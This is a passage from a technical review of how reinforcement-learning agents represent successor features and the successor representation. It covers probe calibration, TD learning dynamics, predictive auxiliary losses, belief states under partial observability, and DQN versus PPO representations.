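In the experiments, agents alternated between two tasks with different goals, walls or rewards. The new agent generally collected at least as much reward as DQN and several other successor-feature networks, though a network that keeps the features of different states distinct did slightly better in one grid. In a 3D environment where two of the four rooms were slippery, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task well once at least 30% of actions in those rooms could be replaced by random ones.

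The branch may not learn true successor features. Chua and colleagues conclude that it does because they show that the gradient of their value loss is the usual successor-feature gradient projected onto w. But the projected error can be zero while the error in other directions is large.

In the chain with the features "corridor" and "end", w is (0, 1). If the branch outputs 7 for "corridor" in every state and 0.5, 1 and 2 for "end", the resulting values are all correct and both losses are zero, but the true sums for "corridor" are 1.5, 1 and 0. Training on several tasks adds only loose constraints, because w is also an input to the branch and the network can compute a different ψ for each task.

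The evidence that the method works is therefore empirical. A non-linear decoder accurately recovered the exact SR from the new network's successor features, whether the agent had a restricted view or saw the whole grid. For networks that used a reconstruction loss or random features, the decoder was accurate only with the restricted view.

The correlations are less clear. In a grid divided by a wall, with a restricted view, the new network's correlation with the exact SR rose from 0.24 to 0.32. The correlation for a network that also had the TD loss on features rose from 0.21 to 0.34, although the table's caption lists the new network's as the highest. With the whole grid visible, the new network had the higher correlation, at 0.33 compared with 0.26. These differences are small compared with the variation between positions, so they do not show which network is the better control.

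### Developments in 2026

Collapse is still a concern when a network learns its own features. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the method to separate value from the environment's dynamics as well as from the rewards. It avoids collapse because its features are given in advance, but the paper warns that its TD loss could cause collapse if the features were learned.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) builds on Chua and colleagues' network to handle environments whose transitions change over time. Both the features and the successor features then have to adapt, which can make learning unstable. A probe fitted before the transitions change may also fail afterwards because the features have changed, even if the branch has learned the new M.

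Another approach trains the encoder to predict its own next output, with a penalty that keeps the features distinct. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compared combinations of losses on three datasets, and this combination gave the highest average returns. However, it weakens the contrast that DSR provides for calibrating a probe, because the encoder's features also reflect what comes next.

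### Calibrating a probe

The experimenter trains a network such as DSR in the same maze as the ordinary agent, computes M for the network's own policy, and fits one probe to the successor branch and another to the encoder's features. The experimenter knows M and can read off Φ, the table of features for all states, and can therefore first check that the branch's output is close to MΦ. With this check, the experimenter can detect a branch that is undertrained or one that gives correct values but incorrect successor features.

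The branch outputs one vector per action, so the probe should receive their average, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The target must also start at the same time step as the branch's output. DSR includes the present state, whereas Chua and colleagues start from the next one. This difference is easy to miss. *Reinforcement Learning* defines successor features from the next state onwards but gives the formula (I − γP)⁻¹Φ, which includes the present state.

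The probe should succeed on the branch and do worse on the features, but the difference appears only on held-out states. With one feature per state, both probes fit the chain perfectly. When fitted to A and B only, the probe on the branch predicts (0, 1, 1) for C, as before. C's feature is off in both A and B, so the probe on the features predicts the average of their rows, (0.5, 0.75, 0.75). The true row is (0, 0, 2), so the squared errors are 2 for the branch and 2.375 for the features. The gap is small because the probes are fitted to only two states.

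A change of policy separates the two more clearly. Since Ψ = MΦ, the weights that turn Ψ into M undo Φ and do not depend on M, but the weights that turn Φ into M contain M. Suppose the agent on the chain switches to the slower policy, which stays put half the time in A and B, and the branch learns the new successor features. A probe fitted to the branch before the switch then correctly gives (1.33, 0.44, 0.22) for A, but one fitted to the features still gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), because the features have not changed. The agents that Barreto and colleagues trained suit this test well, because their stored policies share one set of features.

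If the probe fails on the branch, we can conclude nothing from its failure on an ordinary agent, because the experimenter may have used too few states, the wrong γ, too strong a penalty, or features from which M cannot be recovered. If the probe succeeds on the branch, failure on an ordinary agent is some evidence that the agent does not encode M, but it is not conclusive. The training loss puts the successor features directly in the branch's output, where a linear probe can easily read them, whereas an ordinary agent might encode the same information non-linearly. Probing the branch's earlier hidden layers as well makes the comparison fairer, since no loss applies to them directly.

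### When successor features determine M

Even exact successor features may not be enough to recover M. The equation Ψ = MΦ holds when features depend only on the state, which *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) assumes in deriving it. Recovering M from Ψ and Φ requires Φ to have full row rank, meaning that no state's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others'. There is then a matrix Φ⁺ with ΦΦ⁺ = I, so M = ΨΦ⁺. Full row rank requires at least as many features as states, so the 256 features in the main network of Chua and colleagues could not determine the full M of a maze with 1,000 states.

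The chain with "corridor" and "end" fails this condition because A and B have the same features. A's successor features are (1.5, 0.5), and they would be the same if A's row of M were (0.5, 1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.5, 0.5). The branch encodes how long the agent will spend in the corridor but not how it will divide that time between A and B.

A linear probe does no better on these successor features than on the value function. The two numbers for each state add up to 2, so the first is redundant given the second. The second is 0.5, 1 and 2 across the three states, which is the value function when the reward is in C. The highest possible R² on all three states is therefore 0.76, the same as for the value function alone. An experimenter who expected a score near 1 would wrongly conclude that the network had failed to learn successor features.

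*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that a single feature can learn to replicate the reward. Learned features can therefore also come close to the case where reward is the only feature and Ψ is just the value function. Reward prediction then doesn't require the other features to distinguish between states, so the control needs another loss that does.

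If the experimenter cannot recover M, they can use MΦ as the target for both the control and the ordinary agent. The experiment then tests whether the agent predicts particular features, such as the time it will spend in each room, rather than whether it predicts every state.

Learned features are also fixed only up to a change of basis. For any invertible matrix B, replacing Φ by ΦB, Ψ by ΨB and w by B⁻¹w leaves every predicted reward and value the same. On the chain, if we replace "corridor" and "end" by their sum and their difference, the features become (1, 1) in A and B and (1, −1) in C. The successor features become (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −2) in A, B and C. With w = (0.5, −0.5), the values are still 0.5, 1 and 2.

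Units in the branch therefore need not correspond to states or columns of M, and they can differ considerably between training runs. A linear probe can adjust for these differences if it is refitted to each network, but correlations and distances between raw activations cannot. This is a reason to give the decoder results of Chua and colleagues more weight than their correlations.

### Successor features over beliefs

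These controls assume the agent knows which state it is in. When it doesn't, the best it can do is keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything the agent has observed. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, by Eszter Vértes and Maneesh Sahani, defines successor features over these beliefs.

In their model, a population of units encodes the belief as a list of average feature values, μ = E[φ(s)], where the average is over the states the agent might be in. A recurrent network updates μ from its previous value and the new observation. The model also learns a matrix T that predicts the next features from the present ones, so that E[φ(s′) | s] = Tφ(s). Applying T repeatedly gives the expected features further ahead, and adding them up with discounting gives (I − γT)⁻¹φ(s). Because this is linear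 in φ(s), averaging over the belief simply replaces φ(s) by μ:

expected successor features = (I − γT)⁻¹μ.

Suppose A and B on the chain look the same, and each state has its own feature. An agent that assigns them equal probability has μ = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the formula gives the average of their rows, which is the best an agent without memory can do. If the agent's memory records that it started in A and has moved once, μ is (0, 1, 0), and the formula gives B's row. Memory can therefore raise the probe's score above the earlier limit of 0.68.

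Vértes and Sahani train the model in two alternating phases. In the "sleep" phase, the model generates sequences of states and observations, and the recurrent network learns to infer the states from the observations. In the "wake" phase, the network infers beliefs from real observations, and the model adjusts T to predict how those beliefs change. TD learning can estimate the successor features from either the simulated states or the sequence of beliefs inferred from real observations. The two methods give the same successor features if the model of the environment is correct and the inferred beliefs are accurate, but can differ otherwise.

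They tested an agent that received only noisy readings of its position in a box with an internal wall, and compared values computed from its beliefs, from its true positions and from the raw readings. They report that successor features over beliefs can support learning in noisy environments where learning a successful policy directly is infeasible.

Under partial observability, a probe's target should be the average of M's rows weighted by the agent's belief. Using the row for the true state would penalise the agent for lacking information it never had. In a small maze, the experimenter can compute the ideal belief exactly from the observations and the transition probabilities.

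A linear probe cannot distinguish beliefs from successor features while the policy and the environment stay fixed, because (I − γT)⁻¹ converts one into the other. A linear probe likewise cannot distinguish M from a code for the current state under these conditions. Vértes and Sahani also describe a version that never stores (I − γT)⁻¹. Its units receive μ as input and feed their activity back through γT until the activity settles at the successor features. A probe of this version would find successor features that the network recomputes from a one-step model after each observation.

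## What learning from reward alone should leave in the features

Networks such as DSR are trained explicitly to predict successor features. An ordinary value learner is not, but each TD update compares the value of one state with that of the next, so some information about the transitions could still enter its features. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle et al., 2021) derives equations for how features change during training in a simplified learner. These equations are still a useful starting point, though later papers have corrected some of the conclusions.

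### The learning equations

The learner estimates the value of each state as a weighted sum of K features, Φw. Φ now stands for the activations of the network's last hidden layer, with one row per state, and w for the weights of its output. The policy stays fixed, and so does P. TD learning changes both Φ and w to reduce the error

δ = r + γPΦw − Φw,

which has one entry per state. With very small learning steps, the rates of change are

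dΦ/dt = α δwᵀ and dw/dt = β Φᵀδ,

where α and β are learning rates. The row of δwᵀ for a state is w multiplied by that state's error. At any moment, the features of all states therefore move along the same direction, w, and only the distance differs.

This model is much simpler than a real deep agent. It updates all states equally often and without noise, and it lets each state's features change independently, whereas in a real network changing one state's features also changes those of similar states. The linear readout is more realistic, since the last layer of most deep agents is linear.

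### The eigenvectors that P and M share

Suppose u is a list of numbers, one per state. It is an eigenvector of P if averaging it over the possible next states only rescales it, so that Pu = λu. The number λ is its eigenvalue. Then (I − γP)u = (1 − γλ)u, and so

Mu = u/(1 − γλ).

P and M therefore have the same eigenvectors, but different eigenvalues. With γ = 0.9, they compare as follows:

| Eigenvalue in P | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
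|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue in M | 10 | 1.82 | 1 | 0.53 |

An eigenvector with λ near 1 changes slowly as the agent moves. In a maze with two rooms joined by a narrow door, one such eigenvector is positive in one room and negative in the other. An eigenvector with λ near −1 changes sign at almost every step, like the colours of a chessboard.

The same numbers determine how fast TD learning reduces its error. If the learner stores one value per state, without features, the part of its error along u shrinks as exp(−(1 − γλ)t). That part falls to 37% of its initial size after 10 units of time when λ is 1, and after 0.53 units when λ is −1. TD learning therefore takes longest to learn the slow patterns that dominate M.

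Lyle and Rowland call the eigenvectors of P eigen-basis functions (EBFs). They conclude that even without reward, a TD learner picks up information about the transitions, because its remaining error lines up with the leading EBF. A single value estimate reveals little this way, because the rows of P add up to 1, which makes the leading EBF constant across states in every environment. Several estimates with different starting points are needed for the remaining errors to span more informative EBFs. In Monte Carlo learning, which uses complete returns as targets, the error shrinks equally fast in all directions, so no such pattern appears.

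### One reward requires only Mr

If w stays fixed, an agent with one reward changes its features only along w, until Φw equals V. In the other K − 1 directions, the features keep their random initial values.

A result for agents that also train w leads to a similar conclusion. In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) studied learners that predict the values of several reward functions, which form the columns of a matrix G. They showed that the features can settle only if multiplying them by MGGᵀΞ gives weighted sums of the same features, where Ξ is a diagonal matrix of how often each state occurs. With a single reward, G is r and Mr is V, so MGGᵀΞ becomes VrᵀΞ, which turns every feature into a multiple of V. Features therefore meet the condition if some weighted sum of them equals V, and the error is then zero. (Learning can also stall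 if no feature correlates with the reward, because w is then zero.) DQN has an output for each action, so it needs one weighted sum per action, which is still far fewer than the number of states.

How much of M the value function contains depends on where the reward is. In a corridor of three cells, for example, an agent steps left or right with equal probability and stays put if the step would take it past an end. P and M then share the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Their eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and −0.5 in P and, with γ = 0.9, 10, 1.82 and 0.69 in M. Subtracting the column averages from M removes the first eigenvector, and the second then accounts for 87% of the variance.

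If the reward is in the right-hand cell, the values are (2.54, 3.10, 4.36), and a linear probe given only these values predicts M with an R² of 0.84. If the reward is in the middle, the values are (3.10, 3.79, 3.10) and the R² is 0.13. The policy and M are the same in both cases. With the reward in the middle, the agent does not need to distinguish the two end cells, even though their rows of M are very different.

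Features that describe the reward in more detail need not help tell states apart. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions that if the reward is known in advance, Pr, P²r and so on can serve as features for the value function. These are the expected rewards one step ahead, two steps ahead and further. With the reward in the middle of the corridor, each feature has the same value in both end cells.

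The value itself should be easy to decode. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained linear probes to predict a puzzle-playing agent's value estimate from its activations, with an R² between 97.7% and 99.7%, depending on the layer.

### Very many prediction tasks

Engineers often add auxiliary tasks, which are additional quantities for an agent to predict from the same features. Each prediction has its own output weights, or head. Lyle and Rowland first consider many heads that all predict the value of the same reward. They fix the heads' weights at random values and let the number of heads grow without limit.

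The change in the features is the sum of the changes that the heads cause. Each head moves the features along its own w, but with suitable scaling the sum of wwᵀ over all heads approaches the identity matrix, so together they cover every direction equally. The result is

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ + rεᵀ,

where ε is a list of K random numbers. Each feature now behaves like a value estimate of its own. The features end up at Vεᵀ, so each is a multiple of the value function. Only their remaining distance from that end point lines up with the K leading EBFs. Without reward, V is zero and the features shrink towards zero, a form of collapse, although the space they span approaches the leading EBFs on the way. Adding heads for the same reward therefore leaves no lasting trace of M beyond Mr.

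If every head instead has its own random reward, the features approach MZ, where Z is a table of random numbers with K columns. Each feature is then the value function of a random reward. On average, these features lie mostly along the leading left singular vectors of M, the directions that capture as much as possible of its squared entries. Lyle and Rowland call these vectors resolvent singular basis functions (RSBFs), because (I − γP)⁻¹ is known as a resolvent. They prove that these are the best K features for approximating the value function of an unknown reward drawn from a standard normal distribution.

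EBFs and RSBFs coincide when P is symmetric, as in the corridor. In the one-way chain from A to C with γ = 0.5, the leading EBF is (1, 1, 1), while the leading RSBF is roughly (0.39, 0.65, 1), rising towards C. The chain also violates the paper's main assumption, which requires a full set of independent eigenvectors with eigenvalues of different sizes, because it has only two independent eigenvectors for its three states. This matters for trained agents because an agent that heads for a goal behaves more like the chain than like a random walk.

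### The experiments of 2021

Lyle and Rowland solved their equations numerically for a random walk in a four-room grid with 105 states, 10 features and no reward. With 20 or 200 heads and fixed weights, the features came to resemble slowly varying EBFs, as predicted. With one head, they hardly changed. When the weights could also change, a case the fixed-weight theorem does not cover, the features of the larger ensembles first resembled slow EBFs but later converged to the EBF with the most negative eigenvalue, which contributes least to M.

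A second experiment used a chain of 30 states with a reward of 2 at the left end and 1 at the right. Lyle and Rowland improved a policy step by step and checked how well four features computed for one policy could express the value functions of the other policies. RSBFs generally did better than EBFs or random features. But EBFs were better at expressing the next policy's value function when the current value function was added as a fifth feature.

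The third experiment added auxiliary tasks to Double DQN, a variant of DQN, on Atari games. The random-reward tasks worked well where real rewards were rare, notably in *Montezuma's Revenge* and in a version of *Pong* that hid the points the agent lost. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, though learning in *Seaquest* was unstable. In three other games that Lyle and Rowland modified to make rewards rarer, no agent learned to play reasonably well. The experiment compared scores rather than features, so it is only indirect evidence that deep networks learn RSBFs.

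### What later work changed

The most questionable assumption was that the weights are fixed. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this greatly simplifies the dynamics. Le Lan and colleagues instead assumed that the weights are always the best ones for the current features. Their main theorem sets G to the identity matrix, so the network has one prediction task per state and its target is the SR itself.

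Under TD learning, the features can then settle only on spaces that P maps into themselves, and of these only the one spanned by the leading EBFs is stable. Under Monte Carlo learning, the best features are the leading RSBFs. Lyle and Rowland had linked RSBFs to TD learning with random rewards, so which vectors appear depends on the learning rule as well as the tasks. Le Lan and colleagues also rank eigenvalues by their real part, correcting the earlier ranking by absolute value. An eigenvalue of −0.99 has a large absolute value, but its part of the error is among the first to disappear.

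| Training | What the features approach |
|---|---|
| One reward, one head | any features that can express V |
| One reward, very many heads, fixed weights | multiples of V |
| Very many random rewards, fixed weights | MZ, mostly along the leading RSBFs |
| SR as target, TD learning, trained weights | leading EBFs, if P has real eigenvalues |
| SR as target, Monte Carlo learning, trained weights | leading RSBFs |

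Simulations on 30 random environments with 50 states each agreed with the last two rows, and the two rules gave the same features when P was symmetric. If P has complex eigenvalues, TD learning may never converge. In an example from Le Lan and colleagues, the agent visits three states in a fixed cycle, and two features trained on the SR keep rotating, although they remain equally good for learning values. A probe's score on a particular column of M could therefore change between two checkpoints of the same agent even if the agent predicts reward equally well at both.

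*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) studies features and weights that are learned together. It proves that the error in the value estimate keeps falling if the environment is reversible, meaning that sequences of states are equally likely forwards and backwards. This condition suits a random walk better than an agent heading for a goal. Under further assumptions, the paper also links the features to the eigenvectors of P. It reports that predicting values for many random rewards was useful in small environments and on Atari.

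*Spectral Bellman Method* (Nabati, Dai and colleagues, 2025) changes the training objective so that the features suit a whole space of possible value functions. This is useful because learning one value function does not guarantee features that suit others.

Deep networks have problems that cannot arise when features share no parameters. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) found that networks can lose the ability to fit new targets during reinforcement learning. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary gradient steps towards imperfect targets. The environments are artificial. Each episode has a fixed number of stages, the agent explores at random, and the future depends on quadratic functions of the observation that the agent has to discover.

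The first informative update provably aligns the hidden features with the quadratic part of the TD target. A stage without reward can learn features this way from a later stage whose value estimate is still inaccurate, but that estimate determines which quadratic functions appear in the target. The theorem guarantees features for predicting value, even in a network that learns from realistic updates. It leaves open whether the network also learns functions that value does not depend on.

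The discount factor also affects what the features represent. In the limit that Lyle and Rowland studied, heads with different discount factors act like heads that all use the average discount factor. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) used a small model in which the heads' weights adapt to the size of their values, and found that the loss with the longest horizon dominates the shared features. They therefore trained three separate networks with shorter horizons and passed their features to a fourth network, which used γ = 0.99 and chose the actions. The typical score improved in 40 of 57 Atari games. Four discount factors shape such an agent's features, so a probe that uses only the final γ may miss some of what the features predict.

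### What a probe should find

Because the slow eigenvectors dominate M, a probe can score well while getting individual entries wrong. In a random walk along a corridor of 20 cells with γ = 0.9, the four slowest of the 19 eigenvectors that remain after centring account for 88% of the variance in M, so a network whose features are exactly those four gives an R² of 0.88. The probe identifies the right part of the corridor but hardly distinguishes the agent's cell from its neighbour. For an agent in the tenth cell, it predicts 1.54 visits to that cell and 1.48 to the next one, while the true numbers are 2.29 and 1.44.

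If a value learner encodes anything of M beyond the value function, it is most likely to be broad structure, such as which room the agent is in. This differs from a pure position code because slow eigenvectors can change abruptly at a wall. The experimenter can see how far the structure extends by scoring the probe on each eigenvector separately. High scores on the first few and low scores on the rest would fit the theory, though in an open arena a smooth code for position could produce the same pattern.

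The theory also suggests a stricter baseline than an untrained network. In the model with one reward and fixed weights, the trained features are the initial features plus multiples of a single new vector, with one number per state. When learning is complete, a linear probe can read nothing from the trained features that it couldn't read from the initial features combined with the value function, Mr. The stricter baseline is therefore a probe that receives the untrained network's activations and the trained agent's value estimates. If a probe on the trained network predicts M no better than this baseline, there is no evidence that learning from reward added anything except Mr.

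A better score could have several explanations, because real agents break the model's assumptions. An agent's policy improves during training, so its features may retain parts of the value functions of earlier policies, each with its own M. Hidden layers can also develop features that help to compute value without being proportional to it. The algorithm also matters, and *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) links the distinctions that a network ignores to its learning objective. An agent trained with an added prediction loss is a useful comparison, since the theory gives a reason to expect it to encode more of M than its value function requires.

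## A gridworld Q-learner with and without a prediction loss

In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) compared small networks that learned the same navigation task with and without an added prediction loss. Their agent moves in four directions through an empty 8×8 arena towards a hidden goal. Its input is an overhead picture of the arena that shows only the agent's position. Each episode starts in a random cell, and the highest possible score is 1.

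The network adapts a design from *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues, 2018), where agents simulate future moves before acting. An encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers, the latent state z. One head, Q, estimates the value of each action from z, and a second head, T, predicts later latent states. Fang and Stachenfeld leave out the simulation and choose actions using Q alone, so T can affect behaviour only by changing what the encoder learns.

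### The prediction loss as a TD rule

All the networks learn action values with double Q-learning. The full predictive network adds two further losses. The first is

L₊ = ‖τ(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ − γτ(zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)‖², where τ(z, a) = z + T(z, a).

If γ is 0, τ only has to predict the next latent state. If γ is above 0, the target also contains the discounted prediction made one step later, as in TD learning. The average error is zero when

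τ(zₜ, aₜ) = E[zₜ₊₁ + γτ(zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

Repeatedly replacing the τ on the right with its own target gives E[zₜ₊₁ + γzₜ₊₂ + γ²zₜ₊₃ + …], the discounted sum of future latent states. Barreto and colleagues use the same rule for successor features, here with the next latent state as the feature. If Z is the table of latent states, averaging τ over the policy's actions gives (M − I)Z/γ. On the three-state chain with one latent unit per state and γ = 0.5, τ is (0, 1, 1) in state A. The head T outputs (−1, 1, 1) there, because τ is the head's output plus the present latent state.

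Unlike in DSR, this loss also trains the encoder, so the features can collapse. François-Lavet and colleagues prevented this with a loss that pushes states apart. When they replaced that loss with image reconstruction, the states did not stay distinct enough.

The second loss, L₋, is such a repulsion between randomly chosen states. Fang and Stachenfeld print it as −exp‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, which would reward increasing the distance without limit. They probably meant the version that François-Lavet and colleagues use, exp(−C‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖) with a positive constant C, which fades once two states are far apart.

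### What happened to the features

The main comparison is between three networks: one trained on reward alone, one with an added repulsion loss, and one with both repulsion and prediction losses. The prediction loss uses γ = 0, so the predictive network learns one-step predictions rather than successor features. With ten latent units, all three networks learned the task, and the predictive network reached the maximum score in the fewest training steps (averages over 45 random seeds). It also needed fewer latent units than the others, an advantage that repulsion alone did not provide.

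Fang and Stachenfeld then projected the latent states onto their three main directions of variation. The reward-only network spread out the states around the goal and left less space for the rest of the arena. This fits the theory of value learning, since values change fastest near a goal. The network with repulsion spaced the states evenly, regardless of which cells were neighbours, while the predictive network's map resembled the arena.

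The reward-only encoder also had a larger share of silent units, which output zero in every state. Randomly chosen states had similar latent vectors in all three networks at first, and training separated these vectors least in the reward-only network.

Silent units limit how well any linear probe could predict M. For an agent that moves at random through the 8×8 arena and stays put when it hits a wall, the best possible ten features would predict M with an R² of 0.75 at γ = 0.9. If five of the ten units were silent, the limit would be 0.59. A low score from the reward-only network could therefore reflect how few units it uses, and a fair comparison would have to account for this.

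The predictive network's map is weaker evidence for a successor representation than it looks. The arena has no inner walls, so a code for position alone would produce much the same map.

The maps are also harder to interpret because neighbouring cells had similar pictures, whereas the performance comparisons used shuffled pictures. All three networks received the same kind of input, so the pictures alone do not explain why their maps differ. But training with the prediction loss may have relied on similarity already present in the pictures. Fang and Stachenfeld also trained agents in an arena where each cell shows an unrelated photograph. A map of the latent states from that version would be more convincing, because its layout could come only from the transitions.

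### Moving the goal

Fang and Stachenfeld tested longer horizons in a transfer task. After the agent had learned one goal, they froze the encoder, moved the goal and retrained only the value head. They compared γ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, using 17 latent units for the main curves and 30 seeds for each latent size. All four networks learned the first goal quickly, but those with larger γ learned the second faster. Any horizon beyond one step seemed to help, especially with more latent units. Networks with short horizons learned curved maps that kept neighbours together but distorted the arena as a whole, while those with longer horizons separated its corners better.

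The horizon was not the only difference between these networks. Fang and Stachenfeld tuned the weights of the losses separately for each γ, and the settings they list for the standard network are as follows:

| γ in the prediction loss | Weight of L₊ | Weight of L₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.8 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

The repulsion is ten times stronger at γ = 0.25 than at γ = 0, and repulsion alone pushes distant corners apart, so the difference between no horizon and a short one is hard to interpret. Above γ = 0.25, the repulsion stays the same and the prediction loss gets a smaller weight. Some reduction makes sense because the targets grow. At γ = 0.8 they can be five times as large as at γ = 0, which can make squared errors 25 times as large. The differences among the three longer horizons are better evidence that the horizon itself matters.

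All four networks were trained with the prediction loss, so this test ranks the horizons but does not show how an encoder trained only on reward would perform after the goal moves.

### Changing the transitions

Another test kept the goal in place but shuffled the connections between all the states, again with the encoder frozen. This time the predictive networks learned the new task less well than the network with repulsion alone. In the main version, the agent had learned the first task while taking a random action 40% of the time and its preferred action otherwise. The predictive features transferred worse when the agent had behaved less randomly.

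The harm shows that the features depended on the old arena, but a position code could cause the same harm. The value head tends to give similar values to cells with similar features, which is a mistake once those cells lead to different places.

The effect of the agent's behaviour is more informative, because the successor representation M depends on the policy and a fixed code for position does not. But less random behaviour also means fewer visits to cells off the usual route, so the encoder may have learned less about them. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training the encoder on equal numbers of visits to every cell and varying only the actions taken there.

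An appendix repeats the original comparison with unreliable moves, where the environment carries out one of the other three actions with a probability of up to 0.5. This randomness should reduce the benefit of prediction. If the same action can lead to several cells, even a perfect prediction of the average leaves an error. The encoder can reduce that error by representing the possible next cells more similarly, but value learning may need to distinguish them.

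### Whose successor matrix?

Fang and Stachenfeld compare the geometry of the features and how well the features transfer, but they do not regress the activations onto M. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a probe could decode M from any of these networks.

Anyone running that regression would first have to choose the policy used to compute P. In most of the experiments, the agent acted at random while learning and followed its own policy only when tested. The next action in L₊ comes from the stored experience, so τ predicts the future of an agent that moves at random. Such an agent steps onto the goal from a neighbouring square with a probability of 0.25, whereas a well-trained agent does so every time. Computing P from the trained agent's behaviour would therefore give the wrong M for testing τ.

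Q-learning, by contrast, estimates the values of the best policy it can find, even from random experience. The two heads therefore share an encoder but relate to different policies. The successor matrices of both policies are reasonable targets for a probe on z, and comparing the probe's scores could show which loss had shaped the features more. When the agent learns from its own partly random behaviour, the stored experience mixes the policies it has followed, so no single policy's M is exactly right for τ.

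The output of T is the natural place to look for successor features, since the loss applies to it directly. Many of its units responded to small areas of the arena, as place cells do, and such units were much rarer without the auxiliary losses. On a circular track, the units' fields tended to shift backwards, as place fields do in rats. But predicting one step ahead is enough to produce a backward shift. On the chain, a unit that predicts C this way already turns on in B. The shift is therefore evidence of prediction, but it would be evidence of a discounted sum only if its size grew with γ.

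### Predictive modules in agents with memory

In the arena, the picture always reveals the state. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, studied tasks where the state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from what it has seen so far. They used meta-reinforcement learning, training recurrent agents on many variants of a task so that each agent learned to adapt to a new variant within an episode.

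The reward-only agent, RL², has 256 recurrent units followed by a narrow layer (the bottleneck), from which the rest of the network computes its actions and value estimates. The predictive agent has the same layers, but its bottleneck also feeds two decoders that predict the next observation and the next reward. Its memory learns only from the errors in these predictions and from a penalty on large changes in the bottleneck between steps. The reward loss trains only the part of the network that picks actions.

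Kuo and colleagues chose six kinds of task in which they could compute the ideal belief exactly. In the simplest, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. The order of the plays doesn't matter, so the ideal belief consists of four numbers: how many times the agent has played each machine and how many times each has paid out.

They trained one non-linear network to predict the belief from the agent's activations and another to predict the activations from the belief. The first network tests whether the activations contain the belief, and the second tests whether they contain much other information. An agent that remembered the exact order of its plays would pass the first test and fail the second. Kuo and colleagues found that even untrained recurrent layers could do well on the first test, much as random activations can fit M.

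These are the mean squared errors for the bottleneck after training, in units of 0.01:

| Task | Belief from activations: RL² | Belief from activations: predictive | Activations from belief: RL² | Activations from belief: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing odds, unequal machines | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accurate hints | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
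| Informative machine | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the second and third tasks, the belief was easier to decode from the reward-only agent. But this agent lacked a compact code, since its bottleneck also varied in ways that the belief did not explain. The predictive agent's code was compact only in its bottleneck. With two slot machines, its recurrent layer was harder to predict from the belief than that of RL² (errors of 21.37 and 11.43, respectively). These errors also depend on how large the activations are, so comparing networks is only fair if their activations have similar scales.

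The reward-only agent, RL², fell further short in the task with the informative machine. One of ten machines pays 5 and the rest pay 1, while an eleventh pays little but its payout reveals which machine is best. The agent has six plays, so it should use the eleventh machine once and the best one five times. RL² learned to play the eleventh machine first but did not consistently use the information it gained. Only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy, both in this task and in the hardest tiger task, where the agent has to guess which of two doors hides a tiger that sometimes moves, using hints that are only 70% accurate.

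When Kuo and colleagues also trained the predictive agent's memory with the reward loss, the bottleneck did not consistently match the ideal belief more closely. Removing the penalty worsened the match in most tasks, so the compact code was not due to prediction alone.

In the tiger task, a probe can find a successor representation even though a belief concerns the present and these agents predicted only one step ahead. The tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does. If b is the probability that it is now on the left and γ is 0.95, its expected discounted time on the left is 10 + 4.17(b − 0.5). This is linear in b, so a linear probe could read it from any network as well as it could read b, even if the network had never predicted where the tiger would go.

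## DQN and PPO trained in the same maze

While Fang and Stachenfeld varied the losses of a Q-learner, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, by Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), compares two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN learns the values of actions, whereas PPO adjusts their probabilities directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. PPO also learns a value function, but only as the baseline for this comparison. Halvagal and colleagues asked which states each network represents similarly. This matters for decoding M because a decoder can't distinguish states that have the same activations.

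### When two states are equivalent

The paper's first example is a 2×2 grid with a reward in the top-right cell. If we fold the grid along the diagonal through that cell, the top-left cell lands on the bottom-right one. Both are one step from the reward, but the agent has to go right from the first and up from the second. If we swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left" whenever we swap the two cells, all transitions and rewards stay the same. The two cells can then count as one state, which leaves three states instead of four and 8 action values to learn instead of 16.

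Such a mapping from a Markov decision process (MDP) to a smaller one is called an MDP homomorphism. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a function f that assigns each state to a merged state, together with a function gₛ for each state s that assigns its actions to merged actions. It has to meet two conditions:

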